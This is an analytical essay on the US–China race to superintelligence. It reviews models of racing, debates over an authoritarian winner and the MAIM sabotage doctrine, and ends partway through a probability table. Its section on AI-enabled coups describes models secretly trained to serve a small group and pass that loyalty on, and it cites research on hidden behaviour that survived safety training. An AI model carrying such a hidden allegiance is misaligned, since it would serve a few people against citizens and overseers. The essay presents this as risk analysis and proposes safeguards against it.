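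A country might even come to dominate without threatening anyone, by outgrowing the rest. Forethought starts from the idea that once machines do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, so a bigger economy grows faster. In its simplest model, output after *t* years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is then *k* times the size of the economy. Take two countries that do not trade, one twice the size of the other, and let the larger start by growing at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. After nine years the larger economy has grown tenfold and the smaller has not quite doubled. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. The formula gives infinite output in the tenth year, so it can describe only part of the process.

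If the other countries trade freely with one another, they grow like one large economy, so the leading country would need to start with more than half of the world's output to outgrow them. America produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks it might pass half, since a rise like Britain's in the industrial revolution would take its share to about 70%. Copying is a more serious obstacle, because taking an invention apart to see how it works is easier than inventing it. Copying helped Japan and China grow faster than America for decades. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only with a determined effort to stop others copying its technology.

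In its view, this would most likely happen through America and its allies extending their chip controls and leaving the authoritarian countries behind. It also considers a Chinese bloc doing the same if China led. The least aggressive route to domination is therefore open to democracies too, and the export controls of the past four years are a small step along it.

Expanding into space could make such an advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest would have resources no rival on Earth could match. Nobody knows whether a slight lead would be enough to claim nearly all of that energy.

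The third outcome, in which China leaves other countries alone and locks in its government's rule at home, is much better for foreigners than conquest. It would still be terrible for many of China's 1.4 billion people, who would lose any realistic chance of changing their government. Panickssery observes that this outcome counts as a defeat for America only if America would otherwise have overthrown the Chinese government. Beijing may well suspect that some Americans intend to do that, which would give even a China with no ambitions abroad a reason to want superintelligence.

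### How rule could become permanent

Dictatorships often soften after the dictator dies. Khrushchev released prisoners from Stalin's camps, Deng reversed Mao's economic policies, and Spain became a democracy within three years of Franco's death. Some rulers are interested in living much longer. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, an open microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the chance of living to 150.

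Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes several ways AI could remove this opportunity for change. Medicine might stop ageing, and digital minds would not age. If AIs made up most of the population, governments could choose their values, and perhaps those of children too. People could also alter their own minds so that they never again doubted a religion or a party.

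It also describes how a government could lock in its laws. Officials would train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it the power to do so. They would store copies in several places so nobody could destroy them all. Later AIs would take over the daily work, and the government would periodically reload the original to check that the newer ones still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution and treating their answers as final.

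A democracy that froze its values when it won the race would also freeze its mistakes. The original US Constitution, for example, protected the slave trade for twenty years and counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one when allocating seats in Congress.

No ruler has ever had any of these tools, so the argument for permanent lock-in rests entirely on reasoning about what the technology would allow. Forethought is not very confident that such events will happen, and puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. One reader objected that several undying institutions with different values might fight one another indefinitely, leaving the future about as settled as the course of evolution. That is a good objection when power is divided, but it is weaker if one state has already gained a decisive advantage, because no rival is left to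 upset the arrangement.

### Whether a Chinese winner would be worse than an American one

In April 2025 someone who was neither American nor Chinese started an online forum thread called *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asking for a justification of a view that Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Sam Altman all seemed to take for granted. The thread assumed for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the interests of whichever government controlled it, and asked what life would be like for a foreigner under each. The replies, and similar debates in 2026, contain most of the arguments on both sides.

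Several people thought an American project would be easier for outsiders to watch. The Chinese authorities suppressed information about the origins of Covid-19 and might do the same with an accident in an AI laboratory. Others answered that leading laboratories publish little wherever they are, and that America kept the Manhattan Project secret. But secrets get out more easily in America. Employees have left OpenAI over its safety policies, and Google's staff protested publicly against a military contract, which would be far riskier for an engineer in China.

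American courts, newspapers and voters can also stop a leader or correct a mistake. One contributor expected American politics to change quickly if AGI destroyed most people's livelihoods, perhaps enough to give everyone an income, because voters would get several chances to demand it. Another thought China was more likely to share the wealth, since the party keeps its billionaires under control while American workers' wages have stagnated for decades. Xi's record only partly supports this. He has campaigned against inequality but has also attacked "welfarism", by which he means benefits that make people lazy.

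Elections give foreigners no such protection. Nigerians cannot vote in American elections, however much American power affects them. Anthropic's refusal to support mass *domestic* surveillance does not protect people outside the United States. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, an American ally, although a year later he said he would not use it. A participant in the thread complained, with some justification, that supporters of America tend to compare the American people with the Chinese leadership. Comparing only the leaders, that participant thought the best argument for America was that Trump would be gone within four years.

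That argument is stronger than it sounds because it does not require Americans to be more virtuous than anyone else. It also underlies the argument from moral openness. Slavery and segregation ended in America partly because people could argue against them in public, and a winner that allows such arguments has a better chance of discovering what it is still doing wrong. China has changed course too, most dramatically when it abandoned Maoism, but its leaders made that change, and only after Mao died. Culture does not explain the difference, since Taiwan shares much of China's heritage, yet it became a democracy in the 1990s and in 2019 was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage.

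The evidence suggests that a more secure Chinese government would not tolerate more dissent than it does now. Beijing crushed Hong Kong's opposition when the party was richer and stronger than it had ever been, and watching everyone will only become cheaper. Security might still make the government more tolerant, because regimes silence critics for fear that talk will turn into revolt, and a ruler who could stop any revolt with a few drones could let people say what they liked. But free speech would be worth much less if it could never change anything.

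One sceptic in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* doubted that the winner's form of government would matter, because neither the Communist Manifesto nor the Federalist Papers was written for a world containing something with the power of a god. The sceptic thought accidents of culture and personality might matter more. This is hard to refute, but if the system obeys anyone, the form of government affects who that is and whether anyone else has a say in its first instructions.

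On the evidence available, an American winner looks better for Americans, much better for Chinese dissidents, and somewhat better for everyone else, though the last of these depends on America remaining a democracy after it wins. Policymakers also rarely get to choose between the two winners. As another contributor pointed out, the real alternatives are more like America reaching AGI 6 to 12 months before China, or 3 to 6 months before.

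### How a small group could seize power in a democracy

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided hurting anyone. Legislators climbed over the fence, and less than three hours after the declaration, 190 of them had voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon failed largely because he depended on people who did not want to do what he asked.

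Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what happens when that dependence ends, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought paper. They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed a great deal of help, from soldiers to hold the streets to officials who keep the government running, and that AI able to do those jobs would make the help unnecessary. They identify three dangers:

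1. **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AIs built to obey him personally. Each replacement might look like a sensible saving until nobody was left who could refuse.
2. **Secret loyalty.** A few people at an AI company could train models to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. Those models would help to build the next generation and could pass the loyalty on, so the same hidden allegiance might end up in the army's robots.
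3. **Exclusive access.** The leaders of one project might have far better AI than anyone else for some months. They could use it to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons while the courts and the legislature had nothing comparable.

A fairly small number of disloyal robots in an army might be enough for a coup, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stood aside.

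The first danger, that an elected leader uses AI to escape democratic checks, is the closest to past experience. Elected leaders in Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela weakened the courts and the press from inside government, and AI would let such a leader remove the remaining checks with fewer accomplices. The second danger, that AI models carry a hidden loyalty, has no precedent in politics. Researchers have deliberately trained models with hidden behaviour that ordinary safety training failed to remove. This shows that part of the mechanism can work, but nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of models.

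This possibility weakens the case for trusting an American winner, because the checks that make America preferable depend on people to carry them out. A judge's order, for example, has force only if a marshal enforces it. The danger is greater in a race, since a government trying to stay ahead is likely to concentrate its best AI in one secret project run by very few people. If those people seized power, they might also behave differently abroad. Forethought thinks America's values and its competing companies would normally hinder an attempt to outgrow the rest of the world, but that a small group that had staged a coup could override them.

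Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards that do not depend on who wins. Developers would train their models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and would let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, require it to obey the law instead of a particular official, and give the legislature and the courts AI as capable as the president's. Nobody has tested these measures against a determined head of state. They would also have to be in place before AI replaces the people who might refuse to carry out an order.

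## What models of the race say about winning

An authoritarian state could win the race, but racing could also make an AI disaster more likely. Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models to weigh these dangers against each other. The models show which beliefs the case for racing depends on, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely each danger is.

### A race that rewards carelessness

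*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

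The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A safety level of 0.7, for example, means a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

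Beliefs about an authoritarian winner enter the model through enmity, *e*. An American would choose an *e* close to 1 if they expected a victorious China to rule the world harshly for ever, but might choose 0.2 if they expected it to leave other countries alone and sell them cheap medicines. The history of dictatorships and arguments about how superintelligence could change a winner's conduct are evidence about the size of *e*.

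### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile when

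*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. If it were any more careful, the follower would gamble and win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
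| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to overtake, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Staying behind gives it the same expected payoff (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by overtaking.

The formula supports Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead makes the leader safer. But halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, and it might be easier.

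The paper gives every team the same enmity, *e*, but only the follower's enmity appears in the calculation above. If America leads, how careful it can be depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be, not on Washington's opinion of Beijing. A believable American promise to leave China's government alone would therefore make America's own AI safer.

### Information and the number of teams

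Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that differences in skill can be up to twice as large as the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
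|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, knowing how capable the teams are makes the race more dangerous, because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that skimping slightly on safety will decide the race. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has to weigh a certain loss of safety against a small chance that this will change who wins. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, since the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and it matters a great deal to who wins. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

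America and China are closest to the last column, because anyone can test the models that each country's companies release. They mainly have to guess about each other's unreleased models.

### When racing is worth the risk

An invented example shows how enmity affects a government's choice. Assume that a disaster is equally likely whoever wins. If America races, there is a 30% chance of disaster and, if none occurs, a 10% chance that China wins. If America paces itself, slowing down so that safety work can keep up, the figures are 10% and 30%. On the same scale of values, the two policies are worth:

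- Racing: 0.7 × (1 − 0.1*e*) = 0.70 − 0.07*e*
- Pacing: 0.9 × (1 − 0.3*e*) = 0.90 − 0.27*e*

Racing is better only if *e* exceeds 1, that is, if a safe Chinese victory would be worse than the disaster. Few people would say that if the disaster were human extinction.

If the chances of disaster are instead 20% for racing and 15% for pacing, racing is worth 0.80 − 0.08*e* and pacing 0.85 − 0.255*e*, so racing is better once *e* exceeds about 0.29. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would destroy a third of the future's value should then race.

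The break-even enmity is the extra chance of disaster divided by the reduction in the chance of a safe Chinese victory. In the first case, both are 20 percentage points. In the second, they are 5 and 17.5 points. Two people who agree completely about the Chinese Communist Party can therefore disagree about racing, because one thinks haste is much more dangerous than the other does.

The example treats China's effort as fixed, but *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If American racing provoked China enough to raise China's chance of winning in the second case from 10% to 20%, the break-even enmity would rise from 0.29 to 0.53.

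Some people who want America to win think that safety would slow it down very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model. If America had ten times as much compute as China, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's. This is a good answer to companies that blame safety laws for helping China. But those laws mostly require testing and disclosure. If making superintelligence safe takes a long pause, it will slow America much more.

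### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main assumptions behind such a race are reasons against it. The paper assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival.

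On these assumptions, other nuclear powers would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for America to avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. America might hide the project, but its data centres would be so large that this would be very hard. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Spying makes matters worse for the leader, which must stop rivals from stealing its work to keep a lasting lead, but gives them more reason to attack by doing so.

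A system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, because slow progress would give other countries time to catch up or interfere. Fast progress would also leave engineers less time to learn how to control the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

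Even if America kept control, the few people running a rushed and secret project could seize power at home, so the project might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

The point about speed is the hardest for Aschenbrenner to answer, because he expects an intelligence explosion and relies on it for America's advantage. He wants a long lead so America can stop partway, but if China could see that lead growing, it would have more time to decide whether to attack.

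Katzke and Futerman show that racing is dangerous, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government might accept a small risk of losing control to avoid a large risk of defeat. In their example, Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If Washington also thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control (an enmity of 1), it will build.

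The answer changes if enmity (*e*) is lower. If a Chinese system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, and Washington valued a world without superintelligence as highly as its own safe victory, Washington would do better to build only if *e* exceeded about 0.44.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Supporters of racing often say that America has no choice. That would follow if the race were a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In that situation, a promise to hold back is worthless unless it can be enforced.

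Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma.

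Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, work out where the boundary lies. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The first gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

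(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating when its rival does not. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 1 − *e*, then *A* − *B* equals *e*, the enmity. With an *x* of 0.2, mutual caution becomes stable once the cost exceeds 0.24 if the enmity is 0.8, or 0.12 if it is 0.4.

Mutual racing is stable in either case. Once one country accelerates, both face the full added risk, so the other may as well accelerate too. The size of that risk still matters in the RAND model, because two cautious countries avoid it altogether. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that the shared catastrophe affects neither side's decision and they race however large it is, which would be right if holding back never made anyone safer.

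Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one reaches AGI. In this version, caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development earns good money from ordinary AI in the meantime. A country that accelerates can also expect its rival to do the same from then on. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, similarly finds that risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

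### Pausing for good, or only for a while

Hunter Ash, who favours racing, argues that nothing like nuclear deterrence can work for AGI. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but people who fear AI think that building AGI is the same as using it. A country that finds its rival has switched on a safe AGI cannot build its own in response. Ash concludes that deterrence would fail unless the chance of disaster was well above 50%.

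A philosophy teacher responds to Ash in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay. In the essay's model, nobody gets superintelligence if both sides keep an agreement to hold back. Breaking the agreement makes sense only if the expected benefit of a safe victory outweighs the expected harm of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes 10%. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good.

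One reader thought that a winner could use the resources of space for whatever it valued, and that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would save him from dying. The chance of disaster would have to be much higher before such a leader preferred to hold back.

How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this calculation, because a side that breaks the agreement has no rival in the race. It does affect how much each side needs to trust the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster, and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each side should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is three times as bad, the figure rises to 62%. In this example, fear of a Chinese victory is a reason to build trust through better inspections rather than to race.

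A temporary pause is different because somebody still wins afterwards. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies this case by extending the 2013 model so that the harm from disaster can exceed the value of a safe victory. The assumed risk of disaster is 15% from racing and zero from pausing. In one scenario, the two countries are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. A mutual pause is then stable if the harm from disaster is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Above 8.9 times, each country would pause even if the other raced. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

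In this version, if one country has an 82% chance of winning when both behave alike, it will pause if its rival does, but the rival will join only if disaster would be at least 3.2 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A long American lead might therefore make America more willing to be careful and China less willing. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a follower that is far enough behind stops taking the risk, because it knows it cannot catch up at an acceptable level of risk.

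The 15% is a guess based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But readers can try other numbers in the paper's formulas, and the main result, that a pause can be in a state's own interest, does not depend on the exact figure.

### How long an agreement could last

Aschenbrenner objects that either side could cheat on a treaty and win. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time the honest side would have to respond. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress by learning from the leader. The follower has less and less left to learn as it closes in on a leader that has stopped, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

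Both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheat could work. After a year, the follower could catch up by cheating for 8.6 months, and after two years, for 5.7. Inspectors would have to find violations sooner, which would cost more. After nearly 19 months, catching cheats often enough to deter them would cost more than the agreement was worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

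These dates depend heavily on enmity. Gan assumes that countries value controlling the future four times as much as surviving without control, which makes *e* 0.8, and says that no evidence guides this choice. If *e* were below two-thirds and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, each country would do best by pausing, whatever the other did, so neither would have a reason to cheat.

Gan also finds that a 12-month pause by both countries would cut the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and that a pause by the leader alone would cut it to 29%. If that is right, America could get most of the benefit of a one-year pause without a treaty. But the leader could not pause alone for longer without being overtaken, and Gan assumes that the danger ends as soon as one country finishes. The calculation also uses a scenario where a single unpaced project has a 75% chance of catastrophe, far higher than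 many experts would accept.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The companies race when the danger of getting ahead of safety knowledge is low. When the danger is high, they can pace themselves without a government's help, and racing is no longer stable. In between, both outcomes are possible. Hiding new models makes pacing harder, because a company can build up a larger lead before its rival notices.

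Armstrong and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, that information is dangerous, but in their 2013 model teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can use information only to judge how much they would gain from carelessness. When teams can respond to each other, they can also use it to detect cheating. American and Chinese companies release new models every few months and can adjust to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is probably the better guide to an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, though they think their results might also apply to the two countries.

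### Races inside a country

The models usually treat America as a single player, but several American companies are also racing one another. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) imagines three competing laboratories that take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the top human experts. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. If only one laboratory slowed down, it would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

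Merging the American projects would therefore reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also give very few people control of the best AI, which is when a coup is easiest. The models of racing leave out this danger, so their case for fewer competitors is weaker than it looks.

### What the winner does next

Most of these models end when one side wins. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what happens next. In the essay's scenario, America reaches AGI a year or two before China. China then knows that AGI is possible and roughly how to build it, declares an emergency and starts to catch up. America has millions of AGIs and perhaps a year to use them.

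Gwern lists some of America's options if it builds AGI first. It could sabotage Chinese projects by hacking, or ask the United Nations to ban them and approve air strikes. It could share the technology to placate China. Or it could do nothing and have a year of economic growth above 10% before the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern doubts that a government would carry out the drastic options, and sees little point in winning if it would not. Asking the AGIs for a better idea would not help either if they could only suggest things the government had already refused to do.

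The American nuclear monopoly is a good precedent for this worry because it ended after four years without a settlement. Gwern thinks that once the Manhattan Project's leaders knew Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects, they should have asked what would come next.

Aschenbrenner argues that AGI would soon produce superintelligence, so America would be far ahead by the time China had AGI and could then offer its deal. This makes sense if the intelligence explosion is fast and America can control the resulting superintelligence. If progress is slower, a year's lead in AGI may give America only a year's advantage, and it would have to choose between coercing China and living with a rival that has caught up.

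Even in the fast case, America would have to stop China from building its own superintelligence later, by agreement or by force. Supporters of racing therefore need to explain which a president would choose and why China would wait for that decision.

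## The threat to sabotage a rival that is about to win

A government that was losing the race, possibly China's, could damage the leader's project before it was finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) centres a plan for keeping the peace on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models.

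Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence alone sabotages the project. Because both sides expect this, neither tries to build it alone. Aschenbrenner thought the vulnerability of data centres was dangerous because it would tempt the losing side to strike, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it could prevent a bid for dominance.

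If the threat works, nobody gets far enough ahead that others have to rely on their restraint. It would work equally well against a democracy and a dictatorship, but it would do much less to protect people outside the two leading countries. Nuclear deterrence kept the superpowers from attacking each other but didn't protect Hungary from the Soviet invasion in 1956. The Chinese government could also still use AI to make its rule at home permanent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that America would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic.

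### From spying to open attack

A worried government would first spy on its rival's laboratories, then covertly interfere with the training of models. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres and then widen the conflict. Starting with the mildest measures would give the rival several chances to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some of this to happen whether or not anyone plans it. To keep it under control, they want governments to meet several conditions:

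1. Each tells the other what kind of project it would attack and how its response would escalate.
2. Each can see enough of the other's work to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs chatbots. At first this would take spying, and later inspections.
3. Neither protects its data centres so well that the other can no longer disable them.
4. Both build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.

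The third condition is that governments stay vulnerable on purpose. America and the Soviet Union did this in 1972, when they limited their missile defences. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that it would be harder with AI because private companies own most of the American data centres (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). He adds that the American industry is so large and has so much duplication that making it vulnerable enough would also be physically difficult.

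### Damage before a breakthrough

Under nuclear deterrence, each side promises to destroy the other if attacked, so neither has to act until missiles are launched, and missiles are hard to mistake for something else. Under MAIM, the state that wants to preserve the balance has to attack first, based on a guess about what its rival will soon be able to build. Mazarr therefore argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

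Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, accept that MAIM is pre-emption rather than retaliation. Their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur, since the project stops either way. They also ask less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until governments could verify an agreement.

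An important weakness of the comparison with Iran is that Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond when America bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. America was more cautious about China in the early 1960s, even though China had no bomb yet either. President Kennedy's envoy raised the Chinese programme with Khrushchev in 1963, and American officials studied ways to cripple it, but President Johnson decided against a strike and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Soviet Union also considered attacking China's nuclear sites during the border crisis of 1969 but did not. If governments were this cautious when China had few nuclear weapons or none, they would probably hesitate to attack the homeland of a strong nuclear power.

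MAIM also threatens a smaller penalty than nuclear deterrence does. A country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, while a country that ignores a MAIM threat may lose only its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that it would lose the project anyway by giving in. Suppose America thinks it has a one-in-five chance of finishing despite sabotage. Holding back would reduce that chance to zero, so the threat of sabotage alone would deter America only if it cared more about the money it might waste than about that chance of success.

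Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. Continuing through several rounds of sabotage would also reveal the rival's intentions and justify stronger measures. This makes the threat more frightening, mostly because it adds a risk of war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly concludes that if sabotage can only delay a project, deterrence has to rest on punishing the country more broadly, which is more likely to escalate.

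### Knowing when to strike

A government can use satellites to count a rival's data centres but not to detect a better algorithm, so it might not know that the rival was close to winning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a strong model that it had built relatively cheaply. Jason Ross Arnold uses this example in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He also worries that America might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a crash programme and attack it.

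Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that their plan at least includes inspections. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspectors. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs the inspectors to know when to carry out the threat. Spying could solve this if it supplied enough information before inspections began. Spies could probably get enough from today's American laboratories, whose security is poor, but Chinese laboratories are harder to penetrate.

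Even a government with good information might not know when to act. Hendrycks proposes a red line at the point where thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. But laboratories automate research a little at a time, so a rival could approach the line in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague red line can still deter rivals. American generals have suggested that the United States could respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But while everyone agrees that an attack on a power grid is hostile, companies do AI research every day. A government that attacked a rival for crossing a vague red line on AI would therefore have much more trouble convincing others, or its own generals, that the rival had provoked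 it.

An intelligence explosion might also happen too quickly for a rival to stop it. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree to draw the line earlier if necessary. MIRI would draw it much earlier, when countries make advanced chips or concentrate them in data centres. Inspectors could check compliance far more easily, but countries would have to give up many useful systems as well as dangerous ones.

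The threat of sabotage under MAIM is most useful when AI progress is moderately fast, so that a lead of a few months grows quickly enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to notice. If progress is very fast, the follower has no time to react, and if it is slow, the follower keeps up and has little reason to attack.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that even a well-timed attack would work. A company can train a model across many sites or move the work after losing one, and a government could put data centres underground. Engineers can also restart training from a saved copy. MIRI gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that the MIRI analysis describes, America and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which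 slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres use too much hardware and give off too much heat to be buried easily, that the supply of new chips is fragile, and that protecting both would take a lot of time and effort. They are probably right about the next few years. But destroying a data centre leaves copies of the model elsewhere, and America has many data centres. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

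A delay could still be useful if it gave the two governments time to negotiate, but it would be much less useful if the leading state spent those months hiding its next project.

### The risk of war

Sabotage could lead to the war it is meant to prevent. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a missile strike on an American data centre to be even more dangerous. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

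Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. In their view, the aggressor is the country that seeks total dominance, and a rival that sabotages it is defending itself. Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to invite attack, which gives this reply some support. But a doctrine can still add to that danger. A general who has spent years preparing to disable foreign data centres, and has told the other side to expect it, may be quicker to recommend doing so.

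Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, assuming that America leads:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| America backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

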